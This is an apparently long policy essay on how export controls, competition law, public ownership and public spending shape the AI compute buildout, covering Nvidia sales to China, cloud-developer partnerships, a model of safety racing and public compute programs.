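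Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

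Some American officials supported H200 sales because they thought the bans were pushing China to replace Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The think tank IFP rejected a similar argument for selling another Nvidia chip, the B30A, arguing that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and that Beijing can guarantee customers for Huawei by restricting imports. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports IFP's argument. But the earlier American bans had given Beijing a good reason to distrust foreign supply, so controls may have sped up China's effort to replace Nvidia even if lifting them doesn't slow it down.

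Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of China's AI chip market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. In a protected market, they could reach that share with inferior chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 and identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools therefore probably constrain China more in the long run than bans on finished chips, which mostly matter for the next few years.

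The cost to Nvidia depends on whether it can sell the chips elsewhere. Jefferies forecast that the remote access rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She may be right for now, but losing a customer will cost Nvidia more once supply catches up with demand. The Treasury has little at stake, since a 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips is about $600 million.

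### Access as a reward

A government that can block chip exports can also ask for something in return for allowing them. The American AI Exports program also offers federal financing, but chips exported through it still need any license that export law requires.

The Gulf agreements came with conditions. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to strengthen its protections against diversion. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

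At Abilene, 100,000 Blackwell chips account for about 200 megawatts of computing capacity, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts, a small part of the one-gigawatt cluster OpenAI announced for Abu Dhabi. Licensing chips in batches lets Washington check whether a buyer has kept its promises before approving more. Washington also keeps some leverage after construction, because the owner will want newer chips within a few years. But it can't easily take back or protect chips that are already abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's site in the UAE.

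Bargaining over chip access can also weaken the controls. CNA reports that the United States opened H200 sales to China after trade negotiations. If Washington relaxes a security rule as part of a trade deal, it will have a harder time persuading allies to give up sales for the sake of security.

### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their land, electricity, capital and suppliers. Members would speed up approval of one another's infrastructure investments and coordinate industrial policy for materials that mostly come from outside the group, such as critical minerals. They would also do joint research on safety and security and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting the buildout will shape how AI is used, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures.

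Allies host little compute but have a lot to offer such a coalition. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers at the end of 2026, but the Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking tools, and South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

American policy has often given these countries reason to resent it. The diffusion rule would have capped chip sales to Poland, a NATO ally, and to India. The November 2026 rule treats Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, as diversion risks but exempts American companies operating there if they file monthly reports. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a license that Amazon doesn't need for its local data center.

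The Match Act would put more pressure on allies. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the bill would let the US government restrict those sales even if negotiations with the Dutch government failed. Congress softened one provision so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

Allied governments could respond by enforcing the controls half-heartedly or by helping their companies replace American parts. Because controls on chipmaking tools depend heavily on Dutch and Japanese companies, the United States has more to lose from such a response than from a slower negotiation.

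## Would competition law or public ownership change what is built?

Export controls leave Nvidia and the hyperscalers in charge of supplying compute. Competition law can limit how far such companies extend their control into other parts of the industry. Public ownership can give a government a share of the profits, a say in decisions, or both.

### How control spreads through the industry

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law, ordered five companies to explain three partnerships. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic. The FTC reported a year later that the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and that the three cloud companies also developed their own AI models.

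The developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. According to the FTC staff report, the investors also got access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such deals could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of essential inputs. The study imposed no duties on anyone. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with only part of the report, and President Trump made him chairman three days later.

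The investors have since bought into each other's partners. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept about 27 percent of it. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon, an early backer of Anthropic, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025).

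Nvidia has influence even over customers in which it owns no shares, because it decides who gets scarce chips first. The Justice Department has looked into whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on designs from Groq, a chip start-up. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* describes the inquiry.

In December 2025 Nvidia obtained Groq's technology without an ordinary takeover, by licensing its designs and hiring its engineers and chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI* values the deal at $20 billion. Such a deal can escape the notification rules for mergers, although authorities may still investigate it. In 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft had entered a merger when it hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff and took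 a license, but it cleared the deal.

### Merger review

American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large deals and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing them. The FTC or the Justice Department can extend the wait by asking for more documents. To block a deal, the agency generally has to persuade a judge.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share millions of AI models and datasets, for $12.93 billion. The two companies do different things, so the deal removes no major direct competitor. The worry is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face to make other companies' chips less attractive.

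Suppose Hugging Face supported AMD's chips badly and lost $50 million a year in profit as users left. An independent Hugging Face would have no reason to do this. But if the poor support moved $200 million of chip sales from AMD to Nvidia, and Nvidia kept half of that as profit, a merged Nvidia and Hugging Face would make a net gain of $50 million.

The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, and is investigating Nvidia's conduct more widely. It hasn't sued, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to all chips and clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In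 $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The FTC has stopped an Nvidia purchase before. It sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, on which Nvidia's competitors depended, and Nvidia gave up two months later.

An agency can also let a deal proceed on conditions. In 2026, the FTC proposed such an order for the advertising group Publicis, which was buying the data company LiveRamp. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Competition Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), Publicis would have to serve competing agencies on fair terms for five years and keep their data separate, and an independent auditor would check that it did. A similar order could make Huang's promise enforceable, but if it also lasted five years, it would expire while Nvidia still owned Hugging Face.

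SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, went through much faster. SpaceX announced the final agreement in June 2026 and had finished the regulatory procedures by August 13, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026). The deal took effect the next day.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may have increased competition. SpaceX's AI business had few corporate customers, Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, and Cursor brought it many programmers. But Cursor, which was independent and relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, now belongs to their competitor. Blocking the purchase might not have kept SpaceX and Cursor apart. SpaceX had the option of paying Cursor $10 billion to "work together" instead, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX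 buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

Merger review affects who controls the route from chips to customers, but it has little effect on how many data centers get built. SpaceX, for example, had its chips before it bought Cursor.

### Separating clouds from model developers

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compare AI infrastructure to railroads and telephone networks. Few companies can afford to build it, and many others depend on those that do. Narechania and Sitaraman propose applying two old rules for such industries, separation and equal access.

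Separation bars a company that owns infrastructure from competing with the users of that infrastructure. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that mined coal could deny wagons to other mines. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. A separation rule for AI would need to cover shareholdings too, or Microsoft and Amazon could keep their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

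A strict separation rule would require Google to split its cloud business from the team that builds its Gemini models. The cloud business would then have no reason to favor Gemini over an outside customer. But Google designs its chips and models together, and a split could make both worse or more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to replace the money cloud companies now provide, which might leave them with less to spend on the largest training runs. The cloud companies could keep building for other customers.

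No American court or agency has ordered such a separation in AI. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the court in 2024 to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025. Six months later, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

### A duty to serve every customer on equal terms

An equal-access rule regulates how the owner treats its customers without changing who the owner is. The hard part is deciding how to divide compute when it is scarce. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips to allocate. Its own AI team wants 80,000, and two outside developers want 60,000 each. Today the company can give its own team all 80,000 and each developer 10,000. If it had to fill the same share of every request, its team would get 40,000 and each developer 30,000.

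Customers would soon ask for more chips than they need, as speculative developers do in grid queues. The company could auction the chips instead, but its own team could outbid anyone because its payments would go back to the company. A regulator would have to check the prices the company charges itself, which would be much easier if the two businesses were separate.

Equal access also conflicts with some safety measures. A cloud company should, for example, be able to turn away a customer it suspects of building malware. But if the law lets it refuse customers for safety reasons, it may use that exception against competitors, so someone outside the company would need to review refusals.

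No federal law imposes a general duty of this kind on AI cloud services. If one did, smaller developers could get more compute, and more of them might reach the frontier.

### The European and British cloud investigations

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers," companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft qualify. It also opened an inquiry into whether the law suits cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

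In June 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that both services qualify, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. It pointed to high switching costs and said that a provider's AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. If the Commission confirms its view, the companies will have six months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

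The European Commission plans to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud units as gatekeepers within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* (November 30). The existing rules limit how far gatekeepers can favor their own products and require them to let customers move their data. Amazon and Microsoft would face extra conditions, which the Commission hasn't published. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google, whose cloud has 14 percent of the world market, compared with 28 percent for Amazon's and 21 percent for Microsoft's.

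Britain has taken a milder approach. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of the British cloud market and that customers very rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status," which would let it impose binding rules. In March 2026, the CMA instead accepted voluntary promises to lower the fees for moving data out and make the clouds work better together, according to Kirkwood (2026), *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*.

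Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026) describes this as pragmatic. Critics doubt that the fees for moving data matter much. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to be Competitive*, argue that the main obstacle is how the largest providers bundle their products. A hospital that runs Microsoft's databases and security software may find it expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud even if moving its files is free. The CMA's inquiry also found that Microsoft charged more for its software on Amazon's and Google's clouds than on its own.

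The CMA is now looking at those bundles. In October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027. Macfarlanes notes in *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) that designation would let the CMA regulate how Microsoft licenses that software for use on other clouds. The CMA says Amazon and Microsoft can do more, and it may still open a full cloud investigation.

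These cases could help ordinary businesses a lot, but they would probably affect frontier developers less. Anthropic already rents from several clouds, but it still doesn't have enough chips and power.

### What the government's shares allow it to do

In August 2025 the federal government bought about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. This option discourages Intel from selling the factories.

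Later stakes had somewhat different terms. When the government took 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, which explores for copper in Alaska, it also gained the right to name an independent director for three years. Neither this arrangement nor the earlier one lets officials decide what the company produces.

A veto can give a government more influence over a company's decisions than a shareholding. As a condition of allowing Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025, Trump demanded a "golden share," which lets the president veto moving production abroad and closing some plants. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company reversed the plan after the commerce secretary threatened to use the veto.

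Officials can also pressure a company without owning any of it. Trump publicly called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the government agreed to buy shares in the company. Ownership adds a financial reason to help the company. If a tariff on competing chips raised Intel's market value by $10 billion, the government's shares would gain about $1 billion on paper, while other companies would pay more for chips.

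There is some evidence that governments are lenient toward what they own. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, and found that the public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which have no shareholders and can't easily go bankrupt, so the findings apply only loosely to a 10 percent stake in Intel. They are more relevant to full public ownership.

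### A public share in AI developers, or all of them

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an annual tax on large companies of 2.5 percent of their market value, payable in shares. A fund would distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. If nobody sold their shares, the public would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years.

Such a fund would spread the profits from AI without slowing the buildout much, because companies would pay in shares and keep their cash. It would also give every citizen a reason to want AI companies to grow. Voting rights could be set separately from the size of the stake. When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board, though it held only about 26 percent of the shares. A public body with a similar power could dismiss managers who ignored safety rules, while one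 with only nonvoting shares could do little more than collect dividends.

Full nationalization would let the government decide what to train. The United States did something comparable in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave the government ownership of nearly all nuclear material and reactors. Congress let private companies back into the industry eight years later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028.

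A president acting alone probably couldn't nationalize the leading AI developers. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners fairly, which would be extremely expensive. The government would also need the developers' data center leases, and it couldn't force researchers to stay.

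A single public project could pause without losing to an American competitor. It might still race against China, and it would concentrate power in whoever controlled the government. The government would also have to regulate a project it owned, and Konisky and Teodoro's findings are most worrying in that case.

### Do more competitors make AI more dangerous?

Economists usually favor more competitors because competition lowers prices. In Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, identical companies each decide how much to produce. With a straight-line demand curve, one company produces half as much as a perfectly competitive industry would, three companies together produce three-quarters as much, and eight produce eight-ninths. Effective competition policy could therefore enlarge the AI buildout, unless a shortage of chips or power limits every company.

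Competition may also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

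A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity," which measures how much it dislikes losing to that team.

Suppose the maximum capability is 1, enmity is 0.5, and nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Four equally careful teams each have a 25 percent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains about 0.005. It loses 0.0025 from the extra 1 percent chance of disaster in the 25 percent of cases where it would have won anyway. Because the gain is larger than the loss, all four teams keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5.

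With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so the loss from cutting safety is also 0.005 and neither team gains. In general, the safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, capped at 1.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows the teams' capabilities | Risk if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% |

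Knowing each other's capabilities increases the risk because the leading team can see how few precautions it can take and still stay ahead. It can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to be smaller when more teams compete.

By this reasoning, a merger that reduced four frontier developers to two could make everyone safer. Shared ownership might help too. Four teams that didn't know their capabilities would again take full precautions if investments in each other's success cut their enmity to 0.25. The ownership links that worry competition authorities could therefore reduce the pressure to race, although a shareholder such as Amazon may have little say over safety at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

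The result depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, every precaution slows a team down, and teams never learn from smaller accidents. In the real industry, several developers sell similar models at once, and some customers pay for reliability. The result is also sensitive to the numbers used. If differences in capability were twice as large, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 would be perfectly safe as long as nobody knew the capabilities. The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the winner cares about. A monopoly that expected other people to bear most of the harm could be careless even without competitors.

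### Who would regulate a few giants?

Leaving the industry concentrated for the sake of safety also makes it politically stronger. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests. Olson's argument about small groups implies that two developers would lobby more effectively than ten. They could support safety rules that shut out newcomers and oppose any that would restrict them.

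In the 2026 midterms, Anthropic and OpenAI's president helped fund opposite sides of the fight over state AI rules, which offers some support for having several independent companies. If one company had owned both developers, lawmakers such as Alex Bores might have had much less money behind them.

Developers could instead stay independent and agree to be careful, but competition law may prevent this. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defense that low bids endangered public safety. A court could likewise strike down an agreement to delay new AI models, even if its purpose was safety. Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements, preferably with a public agency supervising them so that companies couldn't use them to fix prices.

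A binding rule would make an agreement unnecessary. In the four-team example with unknown capabilities, an enforceable minimum safety level of 0.9 would cut the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent without removing any competitors. Regulators would have to be able to measure safety and punish a company that fell short, and both are harder when the government has invested in the company.

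## Can public spending steer AI toward chosen uses?

A government can pay for work that AI companies neglect, even if it owns no part of them, by funding research, lending out computers or promising to buy products that don't exist yet. Public budgets are far smaller than private ones, so this spending changes the direction of AI only if private researchers take up the same work and continue it after the public money ends.

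### Why an early lead reinforces itself

The theory of directed technical change explains how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies get invented. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applies it to clean and dirty energy. In the paper's model, scientists choose which of the two to improve based on where a better machine would earn more.

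Higher prices encourage research on the weaker technology, because its output is scarce. Market size usually encourages research on the stronger one, because more producers use its machines. Existing knowledge also favors the stronger one, because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 percent improvement to a poor one.

The balance depends on how readily buyers switch between the two products, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 3, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of clean energy raises its relative use by about 3 percent. Whenever the elasticity is above 1, market size and knowledge influence research more than price does, so research goes to whichever technology is ahead and puts it further ahead.

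For small steps and equally difficult research, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly the ratio of clean to dirty quality, raised to the power (1 − α)(ε − 1). ε is the elasticity, and α measures how much production depends on machines. If α is one-third and ε is 3, the power is 4/3. If clean technology is also half as good as dirty, clean research earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research. A government would then have to raise the profits from clean research by about 150 percent to attract the scientists.

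If clean technology then improved by 5 percent a year, it would catch up in about 14 years and the subsidy could end. But if the government waited until clean technology was only a quarter as good, it would need a subsidy of about 535 percent for 28 years.

Temporary support is enough only when the two technologies are close substitutes (an elasticity of at least 1.5 in this example). Between 1 and 1.5, the scientists still move to clean energy, but dirty energy use keeps growing with the economy, so the government also needs permanent rules. Even with close substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax alongside the research subsidy, because research that leads to better solar panels in ten years doesn't reduce pollution today.

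There is good evidence that research responds to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite David Popp's finding that higher energy prices led to more patents on energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994. Manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after oil prices jumped.

AI differs from energy in that most of its uses share the same chips and general models, while better coal plants do little for solar panels. A better general model improves both software that assists teachers and software that replaces them. A neglected use of AI can therefore catch up more easily than solar power could, but a government will also struggle to subsidize one use without helping others.

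### AI that complements workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want more research on AI that makes workers better at their jobs. In Science|Business' *We need to invest in pro-worker artificial intelligence research, not automation*, Johnson gives the example of a tool that helps a plumber find the cause of low water pressure. Both economists criticize "so-so automation," which lets a company cut staff but barely raises productivity.

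Employers can often choose between software that helps a clerk and software that replaces one, so the two may be close enough substitutes for temporary support for the first kind to work. But the effect will last only if employers still prefer that kind after the support ends, even though they must also pay the clerk.

Companies may also automate too much if automation lets them avoid paying good wages. Suppose a company produces $100 million of goods and pays its workers $60 million, though they could earn only $50 million elsewhere. The company could replace them with machines that cost $50 million but produce only $95 million of goods. Its profit would rise from $40 million to $45 million while its workers lost $10 million, so society would be $5 million worse off. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies do target well-paid jobs in this way.

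Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering does more good where the social safety net is inefficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, steering becomes more useful up to a point, after which it becomes less useful and the government does better to redistribute income. If AI eventually does most work better than people, public spending on tools that assist workers will help only for a while.

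The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker AI tools. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he criticizes a proposal by Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor to promote technologies that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work expands nurses' capabilities but may lower doctors' earnings. Schools also make scarce skills more common, and nobody considers them bad for workers.

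Gans thinks economists should start by identifying what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. The example of the overpaid workers is one such case, but a grant officer couldn't easily tell which software would be used that way. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) similarly argues that the effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses. *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, proposes giving workers more power and redistributing income.

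These objections are convincing against a government that tries to steer the whole industry. They are weaker where the government is the employer or pays the bills, as in schools and hospitals, because it can try a tool and see how it affects the staff.

### Protective technologies first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should pursue differential technology development, speeding up technologies that reduce catastrophic risks and slowing down those that increase them. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies limit the damage, as a vaccine does in an epidemic. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to cause harm, and substitutes do its job with less risk.

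Temporary public support can be enough only when the technology it funds substitutes for the harmful one. Solar power can replace coal, but a better vaccine doesn't stop a terrorist from wanting to design a virus. A government that funds defenses therefore has to keep paying for as long as the threat lasts.

Many protective technologies also have other uses. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the current boom. Software that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

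Officials may also back the wrong technology. Japan's government spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on its Fifth Generation project, which developed computers built for logical reasoning. Ordinary computers soon outperformed them, and AI advanced through other methods. David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change.

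Sandbrink et al. accept that their approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and they argue that this is sometimes possible. An earlier version, *Differential technology development* (2022), presents the approach as an addition to broader governance. The least demanding form is to fund defenses that are useful against many threats, such as repairing old software or detecting new diseases early, because officials don't need to predict which AI model will be dangerous.

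### Narrow tools and public models

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says the danger of AI comes from combining high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act alone. He would stop developers from combining all three and have them build tools with one or two. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can't do anything else.

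The market strongly favors general agents. A developer can sell one general model to hospitals, banks and programmers, while a protein tool has far fewer buyers. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that customers will also prefer systems that act, because waiting for a person to approve every step is slow. Subsidies for tools would therefore not displace agents unless the government also restricted agents.

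Narrow tools can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that they had changed their drug design software to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

Governments can also pay for models that serve the public. In *AI, Innovation and the Public Good*, Kilic (2025) argues that public research should reduce countries' dependence on a few technology companies. She points to DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that a newcomer with less advanced chips can compete. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose training data, code and weights anyone can inspect.

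A public model is a close substitute for a commercial model of the same quality, but it soon falls behind newer commercial models. The government then has to pay for another, and it can't count on private companies to take over the work. Those companies may instead acquire the developers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Microsoft bought a small stake in Mistral, France's leading AI developer, in February 2024. If a public model is fully open, anyone can also remove its safeguards.

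### What the public compute programs have delivered

Most governments that want to influence AI start by offering researchers compute. This lowers the cost of the work they choose to support.

| Program | Money | Who gets the compute | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $2.6 billion over six years, proposed in 2023 | Researchers and teachers who apply | Pilot since January 2024 |
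| US Genesis Mission | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 | National laboratories and their partners | 26 scientific challenges chosen |
| California's CalCompute | No sum in the 2025 law | Not yet decided | Plan due by January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned, partly private | Companies and researchers | No formal call for proposals by June 2026 |
| UK AI Research Resource and other public compute | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | Researchers and small companies that apply | Isambard-AI supercomputer running since July 2025 |

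The National Science Foundation runs the NAIRR pilot using existing government machines and resources that companies donate. By the fall of 2025, the pilot had supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. These numbers show that researchers want the compute, but they don't measure how much of the work would have happened without the pilot.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Because the department has chosen problems in fields such as fusion and nuclear energy, the mission steers AI toward science more directly than a program open to every subject would.

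California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature provides money, and the state has not built any of the cluster.

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, with about 100,000 advanced chips planned for each, or about a sixth of the capacity of the largest American site. The plan mainly affects where computing capacity is located. A gigafactory in Europe would make Europeans less dependent on American cloud providers, but they could still use it to build the same kinds of AI. In the meantime, researchers and start-ups can apply to use the EU's 19 smaller AI Factories, most of which are built around public supercomputers.

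Britain has struggled to keep its computing plans steady. In August 2024, a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Researchers who had planned around the first promise lost time. Support that stops and starts is unlikely to persuade researchers to change fields.

The four hyperscalers expect to spend about $2 billion a day in 2026. At that rate, they would match NAIRR's proposed six-year budget in little more than a day and the money for the gigafactories in less than two weeks. No public program on this scale can outbid them for chips or lead in training frontier models.

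### Does the money go back to the same companies?

The NAIRR task force wanted to set aside $2.25 billion for contracts with at least six computing providers, with a limit of $200 million for each. The AI Now Institute argues that this would subsidize a cloud market that a few companies already dominate. The task force had complained that these companies had far better access to computing than universities did, so its plan would strengthen the companies whose advantage it was trying to offset. Planners modeled the idea on CloudBank, an earlier program that offered researchers only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM.

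John Etchemendy of Stanford, who helped draft the original proposal, defended renting computing power from cloud companies. He said they spend huge sums to keep their machines up to date, while a government supercomputer would be obsolete within a few years.

The costs suggest that he was too pessimistic about public machines. At the $10 per chip-hour that the Carnegie model assumes, $2.25 billion over six years would rent about 4,300 chips around the clock. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips and cost £225 million to build. Its chips are older, and the build cost doesn't cover years of electricity and staff, but the price gap is large enough that a government should probably buy a machine if researchers will keep it busy.

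The AI Now Institute reports that New York State committed $275 million to build a university computing center called Empire AI, and private donors added $125 million. India also runs a small public facility, AIRAWAT, which rents to start-ups at a discount. But governments that build their own facilities usually buy the chips from Nvidia, so much of the money still goes to a dominant company.

In some partnerships, companies supply the capital for a computing system and the government supplies a site and power. In October 2025, for example, the Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The public gets a far larger machine than it has paid for, but it has to share the compute with the companies.

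The revenue from NAIRR's contracts is a minor concern, because it would come to $375 million a year, split among companies that take in hundreds of billions. The companies' influence over the research matters more. According to the AI Now Institute, some companies that donate to the NAIRR pilot restrict their credits to certain institutions or kinds of work. A scientist who wants to study the flaws in a company's model shouldn't need that company's permission. The government could avoid these restrictions by paying for the compute and letting an independent panel allocate it.

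### Grants and government purchases

A research grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, which suits questions that companies can't turn into a product. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. Grants go up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud division contributes computing.

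OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project. Their money lets it fund more researchers, but makes it more important to choose projects independently, since developers may not welcome some of the most useful results. Part of any sudden increase in grants will raise salaries for people who already do this work.

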